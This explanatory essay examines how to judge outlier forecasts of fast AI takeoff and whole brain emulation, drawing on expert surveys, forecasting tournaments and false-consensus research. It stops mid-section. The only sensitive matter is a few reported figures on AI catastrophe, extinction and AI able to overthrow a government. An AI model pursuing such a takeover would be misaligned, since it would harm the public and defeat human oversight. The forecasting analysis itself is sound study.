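# Outlier forecasts about AI and the far future: why they persist and how to judge them

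## What fast-takeoff and brain-emulation forecasts claim

An outlier forecast lies far from the middle of what a named group of experts or forecasters expects at a given date. Many such forecasts are about artificial intelligence and the far future. Some people expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Some expect engineers to copy a human brain into software and put the copy to work. Others have argued that a thinking machine is impossible, which is also a forecast. Most of these claims will not be settled for years or decades, so anyone deciding whether to act on them has to judge them before the outcome is known.

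Fast AI takeoff and whole brain emulation make good test cases because their proponents have set them out in some detail. They also cover different timescales, with some takeoff forecasts now only a year or two from their predicted dates and the emulation forecasts reaching decades ahead.

### Fast takeoff

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

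In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this in a long series of blog posts. They disagreed about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". More recent writers focus on research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the work of improving AI, the improved AI does that work faster, and progress speeds up again. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them, and much of the dispute is about whether this condition holds. The newer account requires only that AI be very good at AI research, whereas Good's machine had to surpass people at everything before the explosion began.

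Fast takeoff means a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within months or a few years, driven by AI doing AI research. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but that their median dates, which they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later.

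Several of the same people now forecast separate milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. Their later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. A takeoff is fast if little time passes between the two. Its speed is a separate question from when it starts, so a person could consistently expect a fast takeoff in 2060.

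### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The standard statement of the idea, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their terms, a simulation imitates a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Their proposal requires a complete enough record of the brain's parts and of the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought.

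Emulating a brain would take three steps. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into manageable pieces and image it finely enough to show the smallest structures that matter. Software would then trace the cells in those images, find the connections between them and estimate how each cell behaves. Finally, a large computer would run the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings. This plan assumes that detail below some scale, between the atom and the whole brain, makes no difference and can be left out of the model. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation", and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if no such scale existed.

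Sandberg and Bostrom's date for brain emulation depends on how much detail an emulation turns out to need. They estimated the computing required at each level of detail, then extended trends in computer prices to find when a million dollars would buy it. For a model that tracks the electrical state of each small piece of each neuron, they got 2033 if prices followed the supercomputer trend and 2068 if they followed the trend for ordinary commercial machines. Their "rough conclusion" was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if such electrical models are enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The forecast is therefore conditional, and it doesn't claim that anyone will build an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also called the roadmap speculative and "only a first draft".

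Hanson took up the same technology in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson names three requirements that closely match the steps above: fast and cheap computers, fast and cheap brain scanners, and good models of brain cells. Most of the book is about what would follow. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, says it applies present-day social science to a future in which ems run on fast computers, copy themselves and take over the world economy. Hanson thinks that economy might double in size every few weeks. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he calls emulation "a good guess" for the source of the next great economic transition, "sometime in the next century".

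A reader can thus accept one part of Hanson's forecast and reject another. His account of an em economy could be sound conditional reasoning even if ems never arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, make a similar distinction. They separate dated predictions from "scenarios", which describe what follows if certain conditions hold, and from "plans", which describe what someone could achieve if they chose to try. They class the 2008 roadmap as a plan.

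### The terms for judging a forecast

Consensus means the middle of a named group's forecasts, usually the median. At the Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on how much detail an emulation would need. The middle of the answers lay between models of firing neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside them. The outliers in this group were two participants who thought coarser models might do and two who thought an emulation might, at least at first, have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. A median can hide a split. If half a panel gives an event a 5% chance and the other half gives it 95%, the median is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes.

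A resolved question is a forecasting question whose answer is now known, so forecasts on it can be scored. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made about 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Its predictions about the end of 2027 are still open. With enough resolved questions, one can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them will occur. A superforecaster is a person selected for a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical ones such as whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold by a set date. People disagree about whether that skill carries over to questions about 2060.

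The remaining two terms describe how a person arrives at a forecast. An inside view starts from a causal account of the particular case, as when Sandberg and Bostrom list the scanning, interpretation and computing that an emulation would need and ask when each will be ready. An outside view starts from how often similar things have happened before, as when Hanson counts three great transitions in the past (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and asks what a fourth would look like. An outside view can produce a bold forecast, despite its reputation for caution, because the result depends on which past events count as similar. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an outside view is an argument that AI must improve exponentially because so many other measures of computing have done so.

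### Outliers on both sides

Armstrong and Sotala found published predictions ranging from AI being impossible to AI being just around the corner. Both ends of that range can lie far from the middle. If the median member of a panel gives a 10% chance of superintelligence by a certain date, a forecast of one in a million is a much bigger outlier in odds than a forecast of 90%. Moving from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, while moving from 10% to one in a million divides them by about 111,000. The lower forecast may still look moderate, because it is only ten percentage points from the median and the higher one is eighty. It therefore needs far stronger evidence than it may appear to need. So does a claim that AI will make no further progress, if the panel expects a good deal.

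Doubting a particular date is a much milder position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued in November 2026 that superintelligence in 2027 was unlikely but did not rule it out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also warned that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome, but called it a clear mistake to give it no meaningful chance.

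Whether a forecast is an outlier depends on the date and the group it is compared with, as forecasts of fast takeoff show. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" among the leading AI researchers on their panel. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Patel also reported that one of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI that surpasses any human expert before 2029.

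Those forecasters are prominent, but they are too few to substitute for a panel. Even among people who follow AI closely, estimates varied that month. Ege Erdil, who was debating Kokotajlo, gave the same event about 20%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Among such people, a forecast of fast takeoff is no longer far from the middle. The editor's introduction to a sceptic's essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), calls the belief widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety, but this is one observer's impression, given without a count.

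Choosing the group is harder for these subjects than for most. Karnofsky pointed out in *AI Timelines* that no job or credential makes a person an expert on when AI will transform the world. AI researchers know part of the answer, but he compared relying on them alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. An economist, a neuroscientist and a machine-learning engineer might each call a different forecast extreme, and each be right by the standards of their own field.

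### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about outlier forecasts tend to shift between three questions: whether the forecast is right, whether its author knows it is unusual, and how good the author's record is. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one can leave the others unresolved.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls this "a wild claim" that understandably drew many objections. The remark is good evidence that Patel knows how the forecast strikes other people, but it hardly changes the chance of superintelligence by 2030. Someone who knows exactly how few experts share a forecast can still be wrong, and someone who wrongly supposes that most experts share it can still be right. Until a forecast's date comes, only the argument for it and the evidence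 on each step of that argument bear directly on whether it is right.

A forecaster's record is evidence about their judgment, and it counts for more when the old questions resemble the new one. The introduction to Naam's essay credits Naam with foreseeing the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people. That is a reason to read the essay with care, though solar panels and self-improving software may have little in common. Good's record on this subject is one miss, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. One miss is little evidence about calibration, because a forecaster who gives many events a 60% chance should be wrong about four in ten of them. The miss also doesn't refute the argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, because that argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

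## How to establish what a forecast says and how far it is from expert opinion

To check a forecast, a reader needs to know its event, date and probability. Many forecasts also have conditions, which determine what counts as a miss. Writers often leave out at least one of these elements, so the first step is to restate the forecast with all of them included. The second step is to find out what a relevant group of people expects about the same event.

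### Event, date, probability and conditions

The title of the November 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which gives an event and a year but no probability. In the post, they write that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A checkable version would be that, if developers do not deliberately slow down, the probability that such a system will exist by the end of 2027 is above 50%.

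Two parts of that version are still imprecise. The event depends on which research team a company would prefer, which outsiders can't observe directly. The condition also matters a great deal, because the same post recommends an industry-wide pause. If companies did pause in the spring of 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. It would help to settle in advance how long a pause must last to count as "substantial".

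Forecasts of whole brain emulation tend to be less precise. Hanson calls emulation "a good guess" for the next great transition, "sometime in the next century", which gives an event and a rough date but no probability. A critic who reads this as near-certainty and a supporter who reads it as one chance in four are both inventing a number. It's better to leave the probability unspecified, or to try a range of values and see whether the choice matters.

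### Most likely years, medians and scenarios

The year given in a forecast may be the forecaster's most likely year (the mode) or the year by which they give the event a 50% chance (the median). Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and splits the other 45% between later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 30% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can arrive decades after the most likely year but can't arrive before today.

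*AI 2027* took its name from a most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was preparing the scenario. The group kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been a nuisance. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group complained that several newspapers later compared that year with a median from its newer model. In the example above, the same comparison would show a two-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed their mind. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

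A scenario also differs from a forecast in that it links a series of steps into one story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, each continuing from the last, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and repeated the process, and they eventually published two endings. They describe the result as "one of many possible futures". Each added step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

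Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Steps often share causes, so success at one can make the next more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other four then has a 95% chance, the chance of all five is about 65%. A critic who estimates each step in isolation and multiplies the results can get a figure that is much too low.

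An outcome can also be far more likely than any one story that leads to it. If five independent routes lead to the same result and each has a 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. A wrong detail in *AI 2027* therefore makes that sequence of events less likely, but it counts against superintelligence only to the extent that every other route needs the same detail. A scenario may also be useful for planning even if it is unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares AI scenarios to those of defence planners, who prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

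### Who answered, and when

Three projects supply most of the group forecasts that people cite about advanced AI. The oldest is the series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace describes the method in *FAQ*. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views on AI risk would have less effect on who took part. The team also paid respondents.

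To make room for more questions, the survey put most of them to a random fraction of the respondents, so fewer people answered any one question than the headline number of participants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes a figure of 1,714 for the question on human-level AI. About one in ten respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace cites this to show that AI safety enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means that most of the answers came from people who know machine learning well but have not studied where it leads.

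AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As the title suggests, the dates from the 2023 survey are probably later than what AI researchers expect today.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and could earn money for doing this well. They also predicted what the others would say. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, and the two groups differed most over AI.

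The XPT's experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to figures quoted by readers of the announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risks seriously. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are a poor guide to what either group expects now.

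The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to a standing panel roughly every month. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part. The largest group was the 97 staff of policy think tanks, followed by 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Alongside them, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions. This mix of experts suits questions about AI's effect on the economy, but the AI Impacts surveys are a better source for what AI researchers think.

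### What these groups expect

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same summary gives a higher standard, "top human performance". The institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, so that it would not have to judge this itself.

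| Group | When they answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
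| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends (Sarma and colleagues) | Early 2026 | AGI, under varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The LEAP dates are easy to misquote because they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If it does, the experts' median answers put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The overall figures are rough because they multiply medians from separate answers.

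One of the newest fast-takeoff forecasts, by Lifland and colleagues, is a clear outlier compared with LEAP's expert panel. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds to a demanding form of AI before 2028, while LEAP's experts give about a one-in-five chance to a somewhat easier milestone, even with eleven more years to reach it.

But the two sets of answers are six months apart, and Lifland's group changed its view in that time. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its view mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. LEAP's panelists answered before that estimate existed. Their views have been moving in the same direction, but slowly. Over the nine months to spring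 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. The institute's next two waves, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects, so the spring figures are the ones to use for AGI.

### How wording moves the answer

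In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" meant that every occupation could be fully automated. The surveyed researchers' combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for the first and 69 years later, in 2116, for the second, although one would expect the two dates to be close because an occupation is made up of tasks.

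Sarma and colleagues, whose report was mostly drafted by language models and then checked by people, explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the question, which was about when occupations could be automated, not when employers would do it. Perhaps respondents think of surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation", and of things computers already do when they read "every task". Whatever the cause, many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind that both questions measured.

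Smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. Some respondents gave the probability of an event by a fixed year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. The analysts then have to turn each person's few answers into a full curve and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement, so even the 2047 figure depends partly on the statistical method.

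The largest recorded effect of how a question is asked involves small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible but only an opinion. A forecast of 0.001% and a panel's median of 1% may therefore differ partly because the forecaster was thinking in odds and the panel in percentages.

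The wording of a LEAP question has also been disputed. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. Experts' answers for "rapid" averaged 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that panelists had forecast a share of votes. The average would be the same whether every panelist saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" or was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it. In the second case, nobody would expect "rapid" to win.

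According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the point and corrected its report and launch post. The earlier reading still circulates. In December, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gave the figure as a 23% chance. Critics also complained that the three descriptions left no option for progress slower than "slow", and to some readers the slow scenario already sounded close to AGI. The correction did not settle this complaint. Defenders replied that experts had given "slow" only 28%, so they evidently didn't find it too ambitious. But panelists had to pick the nearest of three descriptions, and the low figure for "slow" doesn't show how they would have answered if there had been a fourth.

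### Placing a forecast within a panel

A forecast's distance from the median means little without the spread of the panel's answers. Its percentile, the share of the panel whose answers were lower, takes that spread into account. In late summer 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 60%. Wladawsky-Berger reports 30% for the bottom quartile and 81% for the top. If those are the cut-offs, a quarter of the experts answered 30% or less and a quarter answered 81% or more.

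Someone who said 45% at the time was halfway between the bottom cut-off and the median, at about the 37th percentile, which is unremarkable. Someone who said 90% was in the top quarter, as were many of the experts. Someone who said 1% was in the bottom quarter, but the published cut-offs don't show whether they were at the 20th percentile or below every expert on the panel. Finding out requires the individual answers. Later events don't change where a forecast stood among the answers given at the time.

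LEAP's AGI dates of 2039 and 2065 describe the uncertainty of a typical expert, though they are easy to mistake for the cut-offs for the earliest and latest quarters of the panel. A person whose median is 2039 is therefore not necessarily at the 25th percentile of experts. Across all of LEAP's early questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

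### When there is no consensus to depart from

Sometimes a panel's experts disagree so much that their median doesn't represent a common view. LEAP's experts forecast the share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that would come from AI-discovered drugs. Wladawsky-Berger gives 10% for the bottom quartile and 50% for the top. A forecast of 30% would fall between the two, but hardly any of the experts might hold that view.

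In other cases, the wording of the survey question changes the median by more than the forecast differs from it. A forecast that machines will surpass people at all work in 2080 is 33 years later than the 2023 survey's median for tasks and 36 years earlier than its median for occupations, so the survey can't show whether the forecaster is a sceptic or an optimist. A forecast of 2028 is earlier than both medians.

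Groups can also differ so much that whether a forecast counts as an outlier depends on which group it is compared with. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic, an AI developer, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Someone who doubts this would be in a small minority at Anthropic but in the majority among US adults. The staff see more of the technology than most people do, but they also chose to work there and have a stake in its success. Restricting the comparison to well-informed people would not remove the problem, because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

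Some forecasts have no matching expert survey. Sandberg and Bostrom's informal poll at the Oxford workshop was about how much detail a brain emulation would need, so it provides no median date. Calling their mid-century estimate an outlier would require a survey in which people who know the field gave dates for the same achievement.

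## How to tell whether forecasters know their forecast is unusual

Someone whose forecast is far from a panel's median may know that, or may assume that most informed people agree with them. The forecast usually looks the same in either case. The most direct test is to ask the forecaster to predict the panel's answers before seeing them.

Asking forecasters to predict a panel's median answer can show whether they know their own forecast is unusual. Suppose the panel's median chance of AGI by 2040 is 40%, and two people outside the panel both say 90%. One predicted a median of 40%, so that person knew their forecast was 50 points above it. The other predicted 85% and thought the gap was five points. The test works only if the prediction is about the same event and date as the panel's answers. It must also be about the same group, because someone can know exactly what AI safety researchers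 think and still be badly wrong about economists.

### False consensus and pluralistic ignorance

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices and opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's", and to estimate how many other students would agree. Those who agreed thought about 62% of others would, while those who refused thought about 33% would. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one of them was far off.

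Part of this gap may be reasonable, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989. A student with no other information can treat their own choice as a sample of one. If every possible share of willing students seemed equally likely beforehand, the student's best estimate of that share is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, if they agreed and (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33%, if they refused. The students' estimates were close to these. People forecasting AGI have less excuse for relying on their own opinion, because they can easily find better evidence by looking up what LEAP's experts said.

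A forecaster affected by false consensus doesn't realise that their view is rare. The opposite error is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but each thinks that few others do. After a confusing lecture, for example, every student may stay quiet because each takes the others' silence for understanding. If people who wrongly think they are outliers keep quiet, the apparent consensus drifts away from what people actually believe.

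### Predictions of others in the XPT

The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, asked forecasters to predict other people's forecasts because they couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to teams and each team predicts another team's median answer. The scores are ready within days. If the teams can't collude and each expects the other to study the question seriously, the best strategy should be to estimate the true answer as well as possible and predict that. Karger and colleagues still considered these scores imperfect proxies for accuracy, to be trusted only where they prove useful, for instance by predicting results that people can check.

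In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts for years after 2030 and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. More accurate predictions of others' forecasts earned higher scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including nuclear war and disease. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reported that the pattern held among experts and among superforecasters. The table gives median forecasts for 2100, where "catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years.

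| Group | AI catastrophe | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| The fifth of AI experts who predicted others best (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

These results are weak evidence that the people who understood the debate best were the least worried. The last row is based on five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just have known their friends' opinions.

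The scoring could also reward people for having common views. Most superforecasters gave low estimates, so a participant who gave a low estimate and assumed superforecasters would agree could score well on that part of the task without any insight into other people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters who predicted others best gave extinction from AI a 0.088% chance, less than a quarter of their group's median.

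In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found what looks like false consensus among the participants most convinced of the danger from AI. These participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that danger. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme over the long range but not the short range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

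Alternatively, some participants may have been more worried than they admitted. One person who gave extinction from AI a 22% chance wrote afterwards that many others had perhaps treated a well-known estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to look crazier than that. This person could have correctly noticed pluralistic ignorance, or could have shown false consensus by finding it hard to believe that others were less worried. We can't tell which from the forecasts, because they include only what people were willing to write down.

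The results also depend on who took part. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalled that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were just wrong about the risks. A participant who expected superforecasters to be very sceptical might therefore have lost points despite being right about superforecasters in general.

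### Predictions of others in the digital minds survey

In early 2025, some experts underestimated how many of their peers shared their view. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, including conscious whole brain emulations. Participants gave their own probability in answer to "How likely are digital minds by 2040?" and predicted "the median response of other experts in your group".

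| Group | Number of people | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| People with no specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

An AI expert who answered 50% and predicted a median of 32% would have thought their forecast was much higher than most of their colleagues', when it was actually the median. This 18-point error was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the digital minds researchers' 8.5-point error was not. The professional forecasters erred in the other direction, but there were too few of them for a reliable test.

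Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the AI experts' error. The experts may have thought they had special insight, or that their peers were too conservative. Professional pressure may have kept people from voicing early dates, which would be a case of pluralistic ignorance. Or the survey may have attracted people who expected digital minds soon, and participants may not have allowed for this enough.

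These explanations also don't fully account for how similar the predictions were. Four of the five groups predicted a median between 30% and 34%, although the actual medians ran from 15% to 50%. Participants may have had a shared impression of what "experts" think and applied it to whichever group they belonged to. If so, the philosophers and the people without specific expertise predicted well partly because their groups' actual medians happened to be close to that shared impression.

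The same participants were better at guessing their colleagues' answers to another question, which asked what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. All four expert groups guessed too low, by 3.6 to 8.4 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Forecasters can therefore know their colleagues' opinions well on one subject and poorly on a closely related one.

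Among Caviola and Saad's participants, those who predicted others' views well tended to expect faster growth in digital minds' total capacity to fare well or badly. The strongest correlation between predicting others well and views about digital minds had a p-value of 0.009, but the analysis tested about fifty correlations, and none passed the stricter threshold of 0.001 needed for that many tests. Good predictors in the XPT, by contrast, tended to give lower risks. Across the two projects, there is no consistent sign that knowing other people's opinions goes with either bold or cautious forecasts.

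### The surprisingly popular answer

People's predictions of how others will answer can sometimes also help identify the right answer. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed favouring the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people reject it. Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it's a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

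Suppose that 65 people out of 100 say yes and 35 say no, and that everyone also predicts how many will say yes. Those who said yes predict 84% on average. Those who said no predict 75%, because they know that answering yes is an easy mistake to make. The average prediction is (0.65 × 84) + (0.35 × 75), or about 81%, which leaves about 19% for "no". "No" actually got 35%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and in this example it is correct.

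This happens because people who are unsure have to consider how the vote would go if they were wrong. Suppose everyone knows that 35% of people would answer no if Philadelphia were not the capital, and only 10% would if it were. Someone who sees a 24% chance that it isn't the capital should predict that (0.24 × 35) + (0.76 × 10), or about 16%, will answer no. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should predict 25%. Anyone who thinks Philadelphia might be the capital will predict less than 35%, because only 10% would answer no if it were. The true answer therefore gets more votes than people predict on average, whether or not it wins.

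This method works only if some respondents have real evidence, and if people have a fair idea of how others would answer in each case and answer honestly themselves. A question about 2060 may not meet these conditions. If nobody has knowledge that bears on the answer, a view may be surprisingly popular only because people misjudged who was taking the survey.

The digital minds survey shows the difficulty. The rule is for choosing between answers, so applying it to median probabilities is a stretch, but the natural extension would be to move towards whichever side was more popular than expected. The median among AI experts was 50%, which was 18 points higher than predicted and suggests moving up. The median among professional forecasters was 15%, which was about 15 points lower than predicted and suggests moving down. Both groups answered the same question, so the adjustment would push their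 medians further apart, and at most one would move towards the truth.

The rule also doesn't favor a view just because the person who holds it knows they are in a minority. A person who says that Harrisburg is the capital and expects most people to disagree is in the same position as a crank who knows that almost nobody believes them. The two cases differ in how many people agree. If 2% of a panel share the crank's view and the panel predicted 3%, the view is less popular than expected, even if the crank predicted exactly 2%.

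### What forecasters have written about the disagreement

Many outlier forecasters have never taken part in a survey of this kind, so evidence of whether they know their forecast is unusual has to come from their writing. The most useful passages are those where they name the people who disagree and give those people's reasons, since almost anyone can write that a forecast "may sound crazy".

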